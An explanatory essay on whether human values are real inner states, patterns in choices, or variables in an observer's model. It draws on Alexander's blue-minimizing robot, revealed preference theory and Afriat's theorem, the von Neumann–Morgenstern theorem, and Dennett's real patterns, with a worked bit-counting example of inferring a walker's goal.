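# Are Human Values Real, or Part of a Model? Behaviourist and Model-Based Accounts of Preferences

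## What it means to ask whether values are real

People explain each other's actions by citing values. We might say, for example, that a colleague turned down a promotion because he puts his family first. Such explanations work well enough that most people take values to be things a mind contains. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about this. Some hold that preferences and values are real inner states that help to cause what a person does. Others treat them as a short way of describing what the person does, or as variables in a simplified model that people use to predict others and themselves. The question matters in practice because many AI researchers hope to build systems that serve human values, which assumes that there is something definite to serve. The *Human Values* page on LessWrong, a forum where much early writing about AI safety appeared, defines human values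 as "the things we care about" and that we would want a superintelligent AI to look after.

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) illustrates the disagreement with a robot that has a camera and a laser on a turret. Its whole program is a loop. At each step, the robot moves forward a fixed distance, sweeps the camera across the scene, and computes the average red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the world that corresponds to the blue patch, and then continues. Someone watching might take it for a surgical robot that burns away dyed cancer cells, or a weapon against terrorists who wear blue uniforms. Either way, the observer would ascribe to it the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world.

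Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot does not fire when its camera passes over the projector, but it fires at the hologram every time, and the laser goes straight through. A machine that wanted less blue would have destroyed the projector. Next, someone fits a lens over the camera that inverts colours, so that blue looks yellow and yellow looks blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this, since its program contains no instruction about lenses, and from then on it shoots yellow things instead of blue ones.

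In another version, the robot has human-level intelligence in a side module. The module cannot read the robot's source code and learns about the robot only by watching what it does. Like the outside observer, it may well conclude that it is on a "holy quest" against blue. Teaching it how holograms work doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because the program still runs and fires the laser. With the lens on, the module notices that it is shooting yellow objects. It is horrified and ashamed, and cannot understand why it no longer has the will to destroy blue ones. When it seeks advice, a parody of the economist Robin Hanson tells it that it contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, who might take turns. A parody of Anna Salamon, who teaches rationality, recommends techniques for keeping its goal in focus.

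Alexander grants that these diagnoses are partly right, but he thinks the mistake began with the name "blue-minimizing robot". Describing the goal more carefully does not help. He compares saying that the robot minimises whatever its visual system currently registers as blue, holograms excepted, to overfitting a curve by adding terms to a formula until it passes through every point but explains none of them. The robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and if anyone had a goal, it was the agency that ordered the robot.

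### Three accounts of what the robot wants

One could answer "what does it want?" only by describing what the robot does, including how it responds to the hologram and the lens. It fires at whatever registers as blue. This approach is behaviourism, which Dietrich and List (2016) define in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* as the view that preferences, beliefs and other mental states in social science are only constructs that redescribe behaviour. It survives in economics as revealed preference theory, which derives preferences from choices. Beck (2024) notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that the theory still has considerable influence among economists.

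A behaviourist need not call the robot a blue-minimiser, though. Soares (2023), in *Ability to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks Correlates with Wanting Things in the Behaviorist Sense*, counts a system as wanting an outcome if it keeps reorienting towards that outcome whatever obstacle it meets, and makes no claim about its internal states. By this test, an ordinary blender does not want to blend apples, but one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in would. Alexander's robot fails the test for wanting less blue because it does not reorient when it meets an obstacle.

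Mentalism is the view that preferences are real inner states that help to cause choices. Dietrich and List, who defend it, compare preferences to electrons, which physicists take to exist although nobody observes them directly. A mentalist who opened up the robot would find a threshold and a rule for firing, but no representation of how much blue the world contains. In the discussion under Alexander's post, Wei Dai proposed a robot that behaves identically but models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, assigns negative utility to blue cells, and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. Although no observer could tell the two robots apart from their movements, a mentalist would say they want different things, a distinction that behaviourism does not allow.

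Wei Dai's own question was harder. What does his robot "actually want", given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells? One reader answered that it wants to reduce the number of blue cells according to its current model, and that this probably doesn't correspond to any coherent goal about the real world. Another pointed out that altering the camera might serve the robot just as well as shooting. So even when an inner state exists, it can be unclear what that state is about.

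The model-based account treats a goal as part of an observer's description of a system. This use of "model-based" is unrelated to model-based reinforcement learning, where a system plans with a model of the world. "Blue-minimiser" was a variable in the observer's model of the robot, useful in rooms with ordinary blue objects and misleading in the room with the projector. On this account, human values are also variables in a model. They help to predict behaviour that other processes produce, and they need not correspond one for one to anything in the mind. The side module extends the idea to self-knowledge, because it has no better access to the program than the observer has and arrives at the same variable.

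Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, propose that the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about the person's values. They hold that values are "a thing" exactly to the extent that one consistent set of valuations compactly describes many of those signals. If the signals do not compress well in this way, they accept that the sceptic who denies that there is anything to estimate "would be entirely correct".

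The difference between the model-based account and mentalism is less obvious. Dietrich and List argue that if the best theories of choice need preferences, economists should provisionally take preferences to be real, just as physicists do with quarks. They allow that a theory may simplify the states it refers to, as a geologist's model simplifies a volcano. They also borrow the decision theorist Peter Wakker's distinction between paramorphic models, which get the decisions right although their internal processes match nothing in the agent, and homeomorphic models, which get the processes right as well. Mentalists think that talk of values is, or can become, homeomorphic, whereas the model-based account holds that it is paramorphic and that its success at prediction proves nothing further.

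Some philosophers reject this division. Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, argues that preferences are dispositions, rather than behaviour or mental states. These dispositions depend on beliefs, and very different mechanisms can produce them, in a committee as well as in a person. He compares the concept to "force" in physics or "fitness" in biology. His view is close to behaviourism because it ties preferences to choice, but he declines the label. He leaves it to psychologists to explain where the dispositions come from.

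The accounts can also overlap, because a self-description that steers action is both a variable in a model and an inner cause. The robot's side module has no control over the laser, but a person's view of herself presumably does affect what she does. Someone who thinks of herself as honest may return a wallet for that reason. A reader of Alexander's post objected along these lines that humans have "additional structure", in that one can ask them what they want, and they can reflect, or defer to a wiser version of themselves.

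### The basic terms

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, such as coffee above tea. The dispute is over what kind of thing this ranking is. A single choice does not reveal a person's ranking. In Guala's example, Tony and Vincent both go to the restaurant Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio, which he believes is closed.

A value is what a person cares about across many situations, which makes it broader and more lasting than a preference between two options. Not everyone uses the word this way. Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, finds a person's values in the yearning, or "yumminess", that she feels when she imagines something. One reader objected that he values helping sick friends, yet feels only annoyance at the thought of shopping for them. Other readers thought Wentworth was describing desires rather than values. The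 first reader's example fits the broader sense, in which a person can still hold a value when the feeling is absent.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers stand for preferred outcomes. Suppose someone ranks coffee above tea and tea above water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 300, 20 and 1. Risk makes the spacing matter. In the standard theory a rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

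EU(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*),

where p(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to each state of the world *s*, and u(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what the action brings about in that state. With utilities 3, 2 and 1, a coin toss between coffee and water is worth ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2, exactly as much as tea for certain. With 300, 20 and 1 the toss is worth 150.5 and beats the tea easily. Choices under risk therefore rule out one of these functions. They cannot separate 3, 2, 1 from 30, 20, 10, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to each, leaves all such choices unchanged. For this reason, as Dietrich and List point out, most economists see no meaning in the claim that one outcome has twice the utility of another.

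Reward is a signal inside a learning system that strengthens or weakens what the system has just done or thought. For example, the pleasure of a good meal makes a person more likely to return to the restaurant. Armstrong (2021), in *The Blue-Minimising Robot and Model Splintering*, asked what would change if the robot had learned its behaviour from rewards for blasting blue objects. He suggests it would then look like a blue-minimiser after all, though not a well-designed one. The rewards show what the trainers encouraged, but only an examination of the robot's workings could show whether training left a goal inside it.

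Valence is the brain's running assessment of a thought or plan as good or bad. For example, the idea of a cold swim attracts one person and repels another before either has moved. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, used the term in a comment on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. Some drug users say they love the drug, while others say it is hijacking their reward system. Byrnes attributes the difference to whether the thought of themselves pursuing the drug has positive or negative valence.

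A latent variable is a quantity that people don't observe directly but infer because it explains what they do observe. A teacher sees a pupil's marks but not her mathematical ability, which would explain why her algebra and geometry marks rise together. A latent variable can be real, like an infection that a doctor infers from a fever and a cough. A mentalist can therefore agree that values are latent variables. She and the model-based theorist disagree about whether values are more like the infection or the robot's quest.

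### Real values and objective goodness

None of this settles whether anything is objectively good. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes. A person could have values in the full mentalist sense even in a world without moral facts. Her care for her garden might be a definite state of mind that gets her outdoors on wet mornings, even if no fact about the universe makes gardens worth tending. Conversely, if there are moral facts, cruelty could be wrong even if every human turned out to work like Alexander's robot.

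Wentworth draws a different distinction, between what people value and "goodness" in the sense of what parents, teachers and books tell them to value. His central example is a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality, whose attraction to men usually survives the teaching but becomes a source of shame. This distinction contrasts a person's values with the surrounding culture's, and a moral realist would say that both can be mistaken about what is good. One reader raised the case of a sadist who enjoys torturing animals although everyone has taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist might still abstain for practical reasons, such as keeping his friends, and that if nearly all humans enjoyed such torture, they should, by their own values, practise it. As a claim about what those people value, this could be true on any of the three accounts, but it gives a moral realist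 no reason to think that the torture would be right.

### What would count as evidence

Everyday behaviour mostly fits all three accounts, so useful evidence has to come from cases where their predictions differ. When rival explanations imply the same choices, Dietrich and List suggest looking at choices in new situations, truthful introspective reports, and the mechanisms inside the agent.

If a value is a state that causes choices, it should persist when the person enters unfamiliar situations. Tony will switch to Pizza Vesuvio when he learns that it is open, and a mentalist expects that a changed belief or a competing value will also explain other apparent reversals. A model-based theorist expects values to predict well in the familiar cases that shaped the model and to fail in unfamiliar ones, especially when the underlying process responds to something the value leaves out, as the robot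 responds to pixels. Behaviourism alone implies little about stability. If choices shift with the setting, a behaviourist can include the setting in the description or conclude that the person has no stable preference, but his description predicts less the more often he does this.

The accounts also differ on self-reports. For a behaviourist, what people say about their values is more behaviour, with no special authority. A mentalist expects honest reports to help predict future choices beyond what past choices reveal, though not necessarily with much accuracy. Wentworth observes that people think they value something a lot and then find in hindsight that they value it only a little. They may have imperfect knowledge of a real state, but he leaves open whether such a state exists. On the model-based account, at least in the form the side module illustrates, people know their values by modelling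 themselves. If so, their reports should go wrong much as a well-informed observer's predictions do, and they should explain their own lapses as confidently and as wrongly as the robot does.

Searching for an inner cause is the most direct test, but also the easiest to misread. Mentalism does not require each value to occupy a single spot in the brain, so failure to find a "value region" would prove little. Dietrich and List reject the idea that psychology reduces to neuroscience. They point out that a cat's desire to eat and its belief about where the food is predict its path through the house far better than any account of its neurons could. Failure to find an organised state, at any level of description, whose alteration shifted choices as a change of values should would count heavily against mentalism. Behaviourism is harder to test this way, since its strictest defenders treat two theories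 that imply the same choices as the same theory. Still, if knowledge of the inner workings predicted new choices better than a full record of old ones, the record would have left something out. A model-based theorist expects the processes that produce behaviour to be separable from the self-model that describes it, so that interfering with the self-model changes what people say about themselves more than what they do. The separation is complete in the robot but probably not in people, and if altering someone's view of herself also altered her choices, both mentalists and model-based theorists could claim the result as support.

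## Preferences as patterns in choices

Behaviourism about preferences takes its most exact form in economics. Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto, and later John Hicks, replaced it with an index of preferences. Paul Samuelson wanted to do without preferences as well. In 1938 he set out to derive the standard theory of consumer demand from choices alone. According to Guala, his one restriction was that a person who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first. Economists now call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, although Samuelson did not use the word "revealed" until 1948. Some historians doubt that he was ever a committed behaviourist. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, count the theory that grew out of Samuelson's 1938 paper among the most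 important concepts in economics.

### From purchases to a utility function

Suppose a shopper spends her money on apples and bananas. The bundle (1, 2) is one apple and two bananas, and the prices (1, 2) are 1 for an apple and 2 for a banana. At prices p, bundle x costs p · x. When she buys x at prices p, she reveals a preference for x over every other bundle y that would have cost no more (p · y ≤ p · x). Her purchases satisfy the weak axiom if no two of them reveal opposite preferences between the same two bundles.

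The following two purchases violate it.

| Prices | She buys | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |

Each time, she pays 5 for one bundle when the other would have cost her 4. Suppose that more is better, meaning that she ranks a bundle above any other that has less of one fruit and no more of the other. Then indifference between the two bundles cannot explain her choices. At the first prices, her 5 would also have bought (3, 1). She took (1, 2) instead, so she ranks (1, 2) at least as high as (3, 1), and therefore above (2, 1). At the second prices, her 5 would also have bought (1, 3), so by the same reasoning she ranks (2, 1) above (1, 2). No single fixed ranking can put each bundle above the other. Her tastes may have changed between the two trips, or she may have been in a hurry, and the receipts are consistent with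 either explanation. The argument needs the assumption that more is better, because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything at any price without contradicting herself.

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, which is not enough when there are more than two goods. Suppose she buys one piece of fruit a day. On Monday an apple costs 2, a banana 1 and a cherry 3, and she buys the apple. On Tuesday a banana costs 2, a cherry 1 and an apple 3, and she buys the banana. On Wednesday a cherry costs 2, an apple 1 and a banana 3, and she buys the cherry. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they reveal a preference for apple over banana, banana over cherry, and cherry over apple. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a strong axiom that rules out cycles of preference of any length. Beck explains that with this axiom, the choice-based approach has the same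 implications for consumer demand as the preference theory Samuelson wanted to replace.

The strong axiom is too strict about ties. If apples and bananas both cost 1, a shopper with 2 to spend might buy two apples one week and two bananas the next because she doesn't mind which she gets, and the axiom counts this as a violation. Hal Varian's generalised axiom of 1982 allows it. If her purchases reveal a preference for bundle x over bundle y, directly or through a chain of other bundles, the generalised axiom requires only that she never buy y when x would have cost strictly less.

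Sydney Afriat had already shown in 1967, using an equivalent condition, why this is the right requirement. His theorem concerns a finite list of purchases at positive prices. Some utility function on which more is better fits every purchase on the list if and only if the list satisfies the generalised axiom. The proof also supplies a recipe for building the function. For each purchase *t*, of bundle x_t at prices p_t, one looks for a number u_t and a positive number λ_t such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

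u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle she bought, and λ_t is roughly what one more unit of money would have been worth to her at the time. For the inconsistent shopper, the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Now swap her purchases, so that she buys (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle costs 4, and the other would have cost 5. Setting u₁ = u₂ = 4 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfies the inequalities, and Afriat's recipe then gives a utility function for *a* apples and *b* bananas:

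U(*a*, *b*) = min(*a* + 2*b*, 2*a* + *b*).

With 4 to spend, she can't get a higher score on this function than the bundles she bought give her. But the function V(*a*, *b*) = *a* × *b* also fits both purchases, and it ranks some other bundles differently. U puts six apples and no bananas (6) above one of each (3), whereas V puts them below (0 against 1). A consistent list of purchases therefore shows that some ranking fits, but it doesn't identify a single one, and doing so is even harder if the observer doesn't know how rational the shopper is.

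Passing the test can also be easy. If prices never change and only her income does, a shopper who spends everything cannot violate the axiom, whatever she buys. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) reviews what economists have learned from applying such methods to data, along with the methods' strengths and drawbacks. Beck notes that economists ordinarily choose a family of utility functions, estimate the one that best fits the observed choices, and use it to predict choices not yet observed.

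### What a representation theorem proves

Afriat's theorem starts from a list of purchases. A representation theorem starts from a whole ranking and gives the conditions under which numbers can reproduce it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s, for gambles. It has four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness). If she ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, she ranks L at least as high as N (transitivity). If she ranks L above M and M above N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M (continuity). Finally, mixing both sides of a comparison with the same third gamble leaves the comparison unchanged (independence):

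L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N,

where ≽ means "at least as good as" and p is any probability above zero. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, for example, must also prefer a coin toss that pays coffee on heads to one that pays tea on heads, if both pay nothing on tails.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when it orders gambles by their expected utility, for some function u that assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose water, the worst drink on offer, has a utility of 0 and coffee, the best, has a utility of 1. The utility of tea is then the chance of coffee, with water otherwise, that she considers exactly as good as tea for certain. If that chance is 70 per cent, tea has a utility of 0.7. The same method gives the utility of every other drink, and the independence condition ensures that expected utilities calculated from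 these numbers match her ranking of more complicated gambles.

The proof's premises describe the person's ranking, not how she arrives at it. Its conclusion is that a function with certain properties exists in the mathematical sense, just as there is a function that assigns each town its distance from Paris. A machine that answered every question about gambles by looking up a choice in a stored table would satisfy the conditions if the choices in its table did, even though it contains no utilities and never multiplies anything by a probability. The theorem does not even show that the person computes an expectation. Dietrich and List observe that, apart from certain structural constraints, any order-preserving transformation of expected utility arguably represents the ranking as well. For example, someone who ranked gambles by the cube of their expected utility would make all the same choices.

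The theorem also depends on conditions that real people are unlikely to meet in full. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, points out that a complete and transitive ranking of everything a person might face would be a remarkable intellectual achievement, so economists who attribute one to a person are idealising. When they say that she maximises utility, they mean that she goes as far up her ranking as she thinks she can, not that she pursues a special good called utility. The theorem does not support mentalism, but it is compatible with it, since the ranking may come from an inner state.

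### The case for mindless economics

In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics" against behavioural economists who wanted to build more psychology into models of choice. By their definition, a person prefers one option to another if and only if she would choose it given the opportunity. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, quotes their remark that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Dietrich and List find three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's paper: that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, that a theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices, and that it should ideally represent people as maximising something.

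The claim about evidence is much weaker than the claim about content, and one can accept it without being a behaviourist. An economist may use only data on choices because she has no other data, and still believe that mental states produced those choices. Dietrich and List compare this to archaeology, where the evidence consists of pots and broken tools but the theories are about how people lived. They also see no reason for a science to fix in advance what counts as evidence, since better instruments and experiments keep adding to what scientists can observe.

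The philosopher Don Ross defends Gul and Pesendorfer differently, arguing that economics is about markets. An economist who wants to know how total demand for coffee responds to its price can ignore the quirks of individual coffee drinkers. This is a good reason to leave minds out of many models, but it does not show that an individual's preference is nothing but a pattern in her choices. Moscati also objects that many economists study individual decisions.

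### Beliefs and the description of options

The main objection to identifying preferences with choices is that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Hausman has pressed this point for more than two decades. Tony, for example, ate at his second-favourite pizzeria because he thought his favourite was closed. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam swallows a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict his choices badly at the next meal. Guala points out that trying to infer Sam's beliefs from his behaviour as well would be circular, because the behaviourist would first need to know his preferences.

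Amartya Sen objects that choices alone may not reveal a person's motives. A guest at a dinner party, offered a large, a medium-sized and a small apple, politely takes the medium one. When only the medium and the small apple are on offer, he takes the small one. He has chosen medium over small and small over medium, and no ranking of apples fits both choices. But nobody who understood him would call him irrational. He may be following a rule of politeness, hoping for approval, or caring about apples and company together. Each of these motives can lead to the same choices, which is a reason to use the wider evidence that Dietrich and List recommend.

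In reply, *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) concedes that economists need some information about beliefs, but only to describe the options. Beck sets out Thoma's two rules, which are that the description of an option should agree with what the agent believes about it and should include any feature the agent perceives that affects the choice. Under these rules, Sam chose something he took for avocado, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks wasabi. The guest chose "a small apple when the only other one is bigger", which is a different option from "a small apple when there are two bigger ones", so his choices no longer conflict. Why he cares about the difference stays in a black box. Thoma argues that this lets economists avoid commitments about poorly understood mental processes, allows their theory to apply to agents who decide in very different ways, and keeps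 the boundary between economics and psychology clear.

This answers the objection from beliefs, but it makes the options unobservable, and behaviourists wanted preferences to be observable. Hausman, in his 2023 reply to Thoma, notes the awkward result that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice when they sit down in the same restaurant. One chose it over another restaurant he thought was open, while the other believed there was no alternative. To tell their choices apart, an economist has to learn what each man believes, and inferring those beliefs from behaviour requires assumptions about what the men want.

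Beck objects to Thoma's rule about features that make a difference. The obvious explanation of why a feature affects someone's choice is that her preferences respond to it. If so, he argues, the rule selects the same features as the older proposal to describe options by whatever the agent's preferences track, and Thoma has only renamed it. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the rule refers only to beliefs and choices. An economist could apply it by changing what people believe and watching what they pick, without saying anything about motives. If the two proposals differ only in wording, Beck has shown that Thoma's wording has no advantage, but not that it is wrong.

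A more serious problem is that describing options more finely can make almost any pattern of choices consistent. The shopper's purchases contradict each other only if a banana is the same good at both prices. Taken literally, Thoma's rule would make the price part of the description of her options whenever it affected her choices in this way, and the contradiction would disappear. The result would be a list of what she bought under which conditions, like the increasingly exact statements of what the blue-shooting robot minimises. An economist who wants predictions has to treat some differences as irrelevant before looking at the choices, and it is hard to see how to pick them without some idea of what people care about.

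People also have preferences about things they never choose. A voter prefers that one candidate win, but she chooses only how to vote. In a game, each player cares about outcomes that depend on the other's move. Moscati reports that Ran Spiegler, Andrew Caplin and others raise this difficulty even for Gul and Pesendorfer's own model of temptation. *How mindless is standard economics really?*, another reply to them, argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. A behaviourist can respond that the voter *would* choose that candidate if the decision were hers alone. Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is not a choice. To predict what she would choose, the behaviourist must attribute to her a present disposition to choose in a certain way if she came to believe that she had the option, and in Hausman's view that disposition is already a mentalist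 preference.

### Whether a pattern can explain a choice

Economists often cite preferences to explain why people choose as they do. But if a preference for the vegetarian dish is the pattern of choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes a particular view of explanation, as does the demand that explanations cite causes. On a unificationist view, showing that many facts fit one pattern explains them. A utility function that covers a thousand purchases would therefore explain them, and a behaviourist can accept this while still holding that preferences are patterns in choices.

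Behaviourism is harder to defend if the pattern is supposed to be a cause. On one influential theory of causation, X causes Y if changing X alone, by an outside intervention, would change Y. Beck applies this to a person who prefers coffee to tea, and therefore also prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. If someone made her hand close on the tea but changed nothing else about her, there would be no reason to expect her to pick the toss for tea, since whatever made her want coffee would still be there. Her two choices go together because they have a common source, which a behaviourist has to ignore to say that one choice causes the other.

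The behaviourist does better to say that circumstances cause choices, which Beck discusses and finds technically possible. This still leaves a gap in cases like Guala's example of two neighbours, Tony and Vince, who both give no money for the Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that the fair won't happen, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. The behaviourist can say that they differ in what each would do if the others contributed. But Tony's regret is evidence that he would contribute, even before anyone has tested this, and Beck thinks that the behaviourist has no plain explanation of why. The behaviourist could record that regretful people often contribute later. A mentalist would expect this without having observed it, because the wish that produces the regret would also produce the contribution.

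Beck's positive case for mentalism rests on an example of Thoma's, in which a woman drinks coffee on ordinary mornings and tea when she has an important meeting, to stay calm. Suppose an economist sees her only on ordinary mornings and assigns coffee a higher utility than tea every day. The assignment accurately summarises what he has observed, but it is false as a claim about the process behind her choices, because it rules out a process that responds to meetings, as hers does. On Beck's view, attributing a preference narrows the range of possible mechanisms without specifying which one is at work, and a behaviourist who refuses to talk about mechanisms gives up this kind of explanation. A behaviourist can still say that the assignment is wrong about what the woman would do before a meeting, but only by including hypothetical choices in the pattern, which has the drawback that Hausman identified.

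### Whether mental states come too cheaply

Dietrich and List's comparison of preferences with electrons depends on treating economics as a normal science, whose best theories posit relations that play the role of preferences. They use functionalism to argue that these relations are mental states. On this view, a state counts as mental because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of, so anything that motivates an agent's actions as a preference does is a preference. Beck argues that functionalism also gives economists most of what Thoma wanted from the black box, because it too leaves open how a state works inside.

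Critics think this makes it too easy for mental states to count as real. Moscati complains that it makes every construct of decision theory real "by fiat". He adds that there is no agreed best theory. Models in the tradition of Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer describe people as deciding by simple rules of thumb, and contain no preferences. If those models are as good as models with preferences, we can't use the argument from the best theories to decide which posits to accept. Dietrich and List count Simon's and Gigerenzer's theories as candidates for the best theory, so their conclusion depends on which theory turns out to be best.

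The philosopher Christopher Clarke doubts that the roles are definite enough, because the everyday psychology that is supposed to supply them is often vague. Beck reports Clarke's example of a person who wants the government to do more about climate change, where it is not obvious what that desire is supposed to cause. Thoma objects that everyday desires are too coarse. People want something like the taste of coffee, while decision theory needs preferences over things like coffee on a morning without a meeting, and people rarely form such attitudes. Beck replies to both objections that economic theory can define the role instead of everyday psychology, and that the whole process that responds to coffee, nerves and meetings can fill it. This meets the objections, but it leaves the mentalist claiming less. "She has a preference" now means that something in her produces the choices the theory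 describes, which behaviourists might reasonably say they never denied.

### Dispositions with many causes

Guala wonders why some economists resist mentalism so strongly if, as functionalism implies, they have been talking about mental states all along without knowing it. He thinks the real dispute is over how much psychology belongs in economics. He identifies preferences with dispositions, which are like the solubility of salt in that one can know about them and rely on them without knowing what underlies them, just as one needs no chemistry to know that salt dissolves.

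A disposition can stay the same while its causes change. Suppose Tony refuses pepperoni pizza three times after getting food poisoning. The first time his stomach turns, the second time he remembers what happened and decides against it, and the third time he refuses out of habit. Each time, he prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza, although no single mental process causes all three refusals.

Guala's strongest example involves two agents whose preferences run in a circle, like the fruit shopper's. A car buyer compares three cars on comfort, speed and price. Car X is the most comfortable, then Y, then Z. Z is the fastest, then X, then Y. On price, Y is best, then Z, then X. To save effort, he compares the cars two at a time and picks the one that wins on more criteria, so he prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A hiring committee of three, voting by majority on two candidates at a time, prefers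 Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown, and Brown to Smith, although each member has a consistent ranking. The formal pattern is the same, but the buyer's circle comes from a mental shortcut and the committee's from a voting rule. Presenting the options differently might therefore help the buyer, but the committee has to change its rules.

Economists and biologists also apply the theory to animals. Laboratory mice that have to work for different kinds of water follow a well-defined demand curve, and hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. Hausman holds that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. They rank options as the agent understands them, and take in everything that affects her choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. In response to Guala's criticism, he now grants that this describes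 only human preferences, because committees, robots and some animals can have preferences with a different basis. His account of human preferences remains largely intact, since Guala agrees that in people the basis is mainly psychological.

A behaviourist who admits beliefs and hypothetical choices holds a position very close to Guala's, and the two differ mostly over whether to call it behaviourism. She can keep the axioms and Afriat's theorem, which work equally well on either view. But she can no longer claim that economists simply observe preferences, and she can't tell from the circle alone whether to change the presentation or the voting rules.

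## What behaviour can and cannot tell an observer about goals

An economist can write down a utility function for a hungry shopper or for a stored table of answers, provided that both choose consistently. An observer needs a different test to decide when it makes sense to speak of goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that it makes sense when it helps to predict what a system will do. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He contrasted this with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics and what the system is made of, and the design stance, which relies on what its parts are for. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick flies at his head. An observer using the physical stance would have to trace the light from the brick to his eyes and the chemical signals from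 there to his muscles.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked whether the states that people ascribe in this way are real. He wrote mainly about beliefs, but his answer also covers desires. He used a program to print six pictures made of 900 black or white dots each. Every picture showed five evenly spaced black bars with random errors added, more in some than in others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. When a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 730 bits for the errors and a few more for the bars, so the pattern is still real. When half the dots are wrong, the errors alone take 900 bits, so the pattern is gone.

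Dennett argues that giving each picture a name, such as "F", would not in general make its description shorter than listing its dots. Sender and receiver would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and most of those names would have to be about 900 bits long.

### A walk across a grid

The same method of counting bits works for goals. Suppose a walker starts in the south-west corner of a 16-by-16 grid and moves one square at a time. An observer records twenty moves, ten north and ten east in mixed order. Each move is in one of four directions, which takes 2 bits to record, so a plain list of the moves takes 40 bits.

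The observer could instead say where the walker was going. The grid has 256 squares, so naming the goal takes 8 bits. A shortest route to it consists of ten moves north and ten moves east, and the walker can order them in

20! / (10! · 10!) = 184,756

ways. Picking out one of these routes takes log₂ 184,756 ≈ 17.5 bits. The total is about 25.5 bits, which is 14.5 fewer than the list. If he later walks to the same square from the same corner, the observer doesn't have to name the goal again, and the walk costs 17.5 bits instead of 40. The goal helps with walks from elsewhere too. From the south-east corner, the shortest routes have five moves west and ten north. There are 3,003 of them, so this walk costs about 11.6 bits instead of 30.

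The receiver also needs the rule that turns a goal into moves, which here is to take one of the shortest routes, each as likely as the others. This rule is a planner, and describing it also takes bits, say 200. For a single walk, the plain list would then be much shorter. But the planner has to be described only once. Describing walks by their goal saves 14.5 bits on the first walk and 22.5 on each repetition, so ten walks save 217 bits, more than the planner takes. The same planner works for other walkers with other goals, so describing one walk of this length by each of fourteen strangers would also save more than 200 bits.

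However, the observer can improve on the plain list without mentioning a goal, by saying that the walker heads north-east, which takes 2 bits, and then using 1 bit for each move. If we ignore the bits needed to state the rules themselves, this description takes 22 bits for the first walk, fewer than the 25.5 for the description with a goal. By the third walk from the same corner, the description without a goal is longer, at 62 bits against 60.5. If the second walk starts from the south-east corner, it is already longer after two walks, at 39 bits against 37. Walks from different places are therefore better evidence of a goal than repetitions of the same walk, because the destination stays the same while the directions change.

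### Rival patterns in the same behaviour

The shortest description is not always the most useful one. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder on each prediction. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that only one of their patterns is real.

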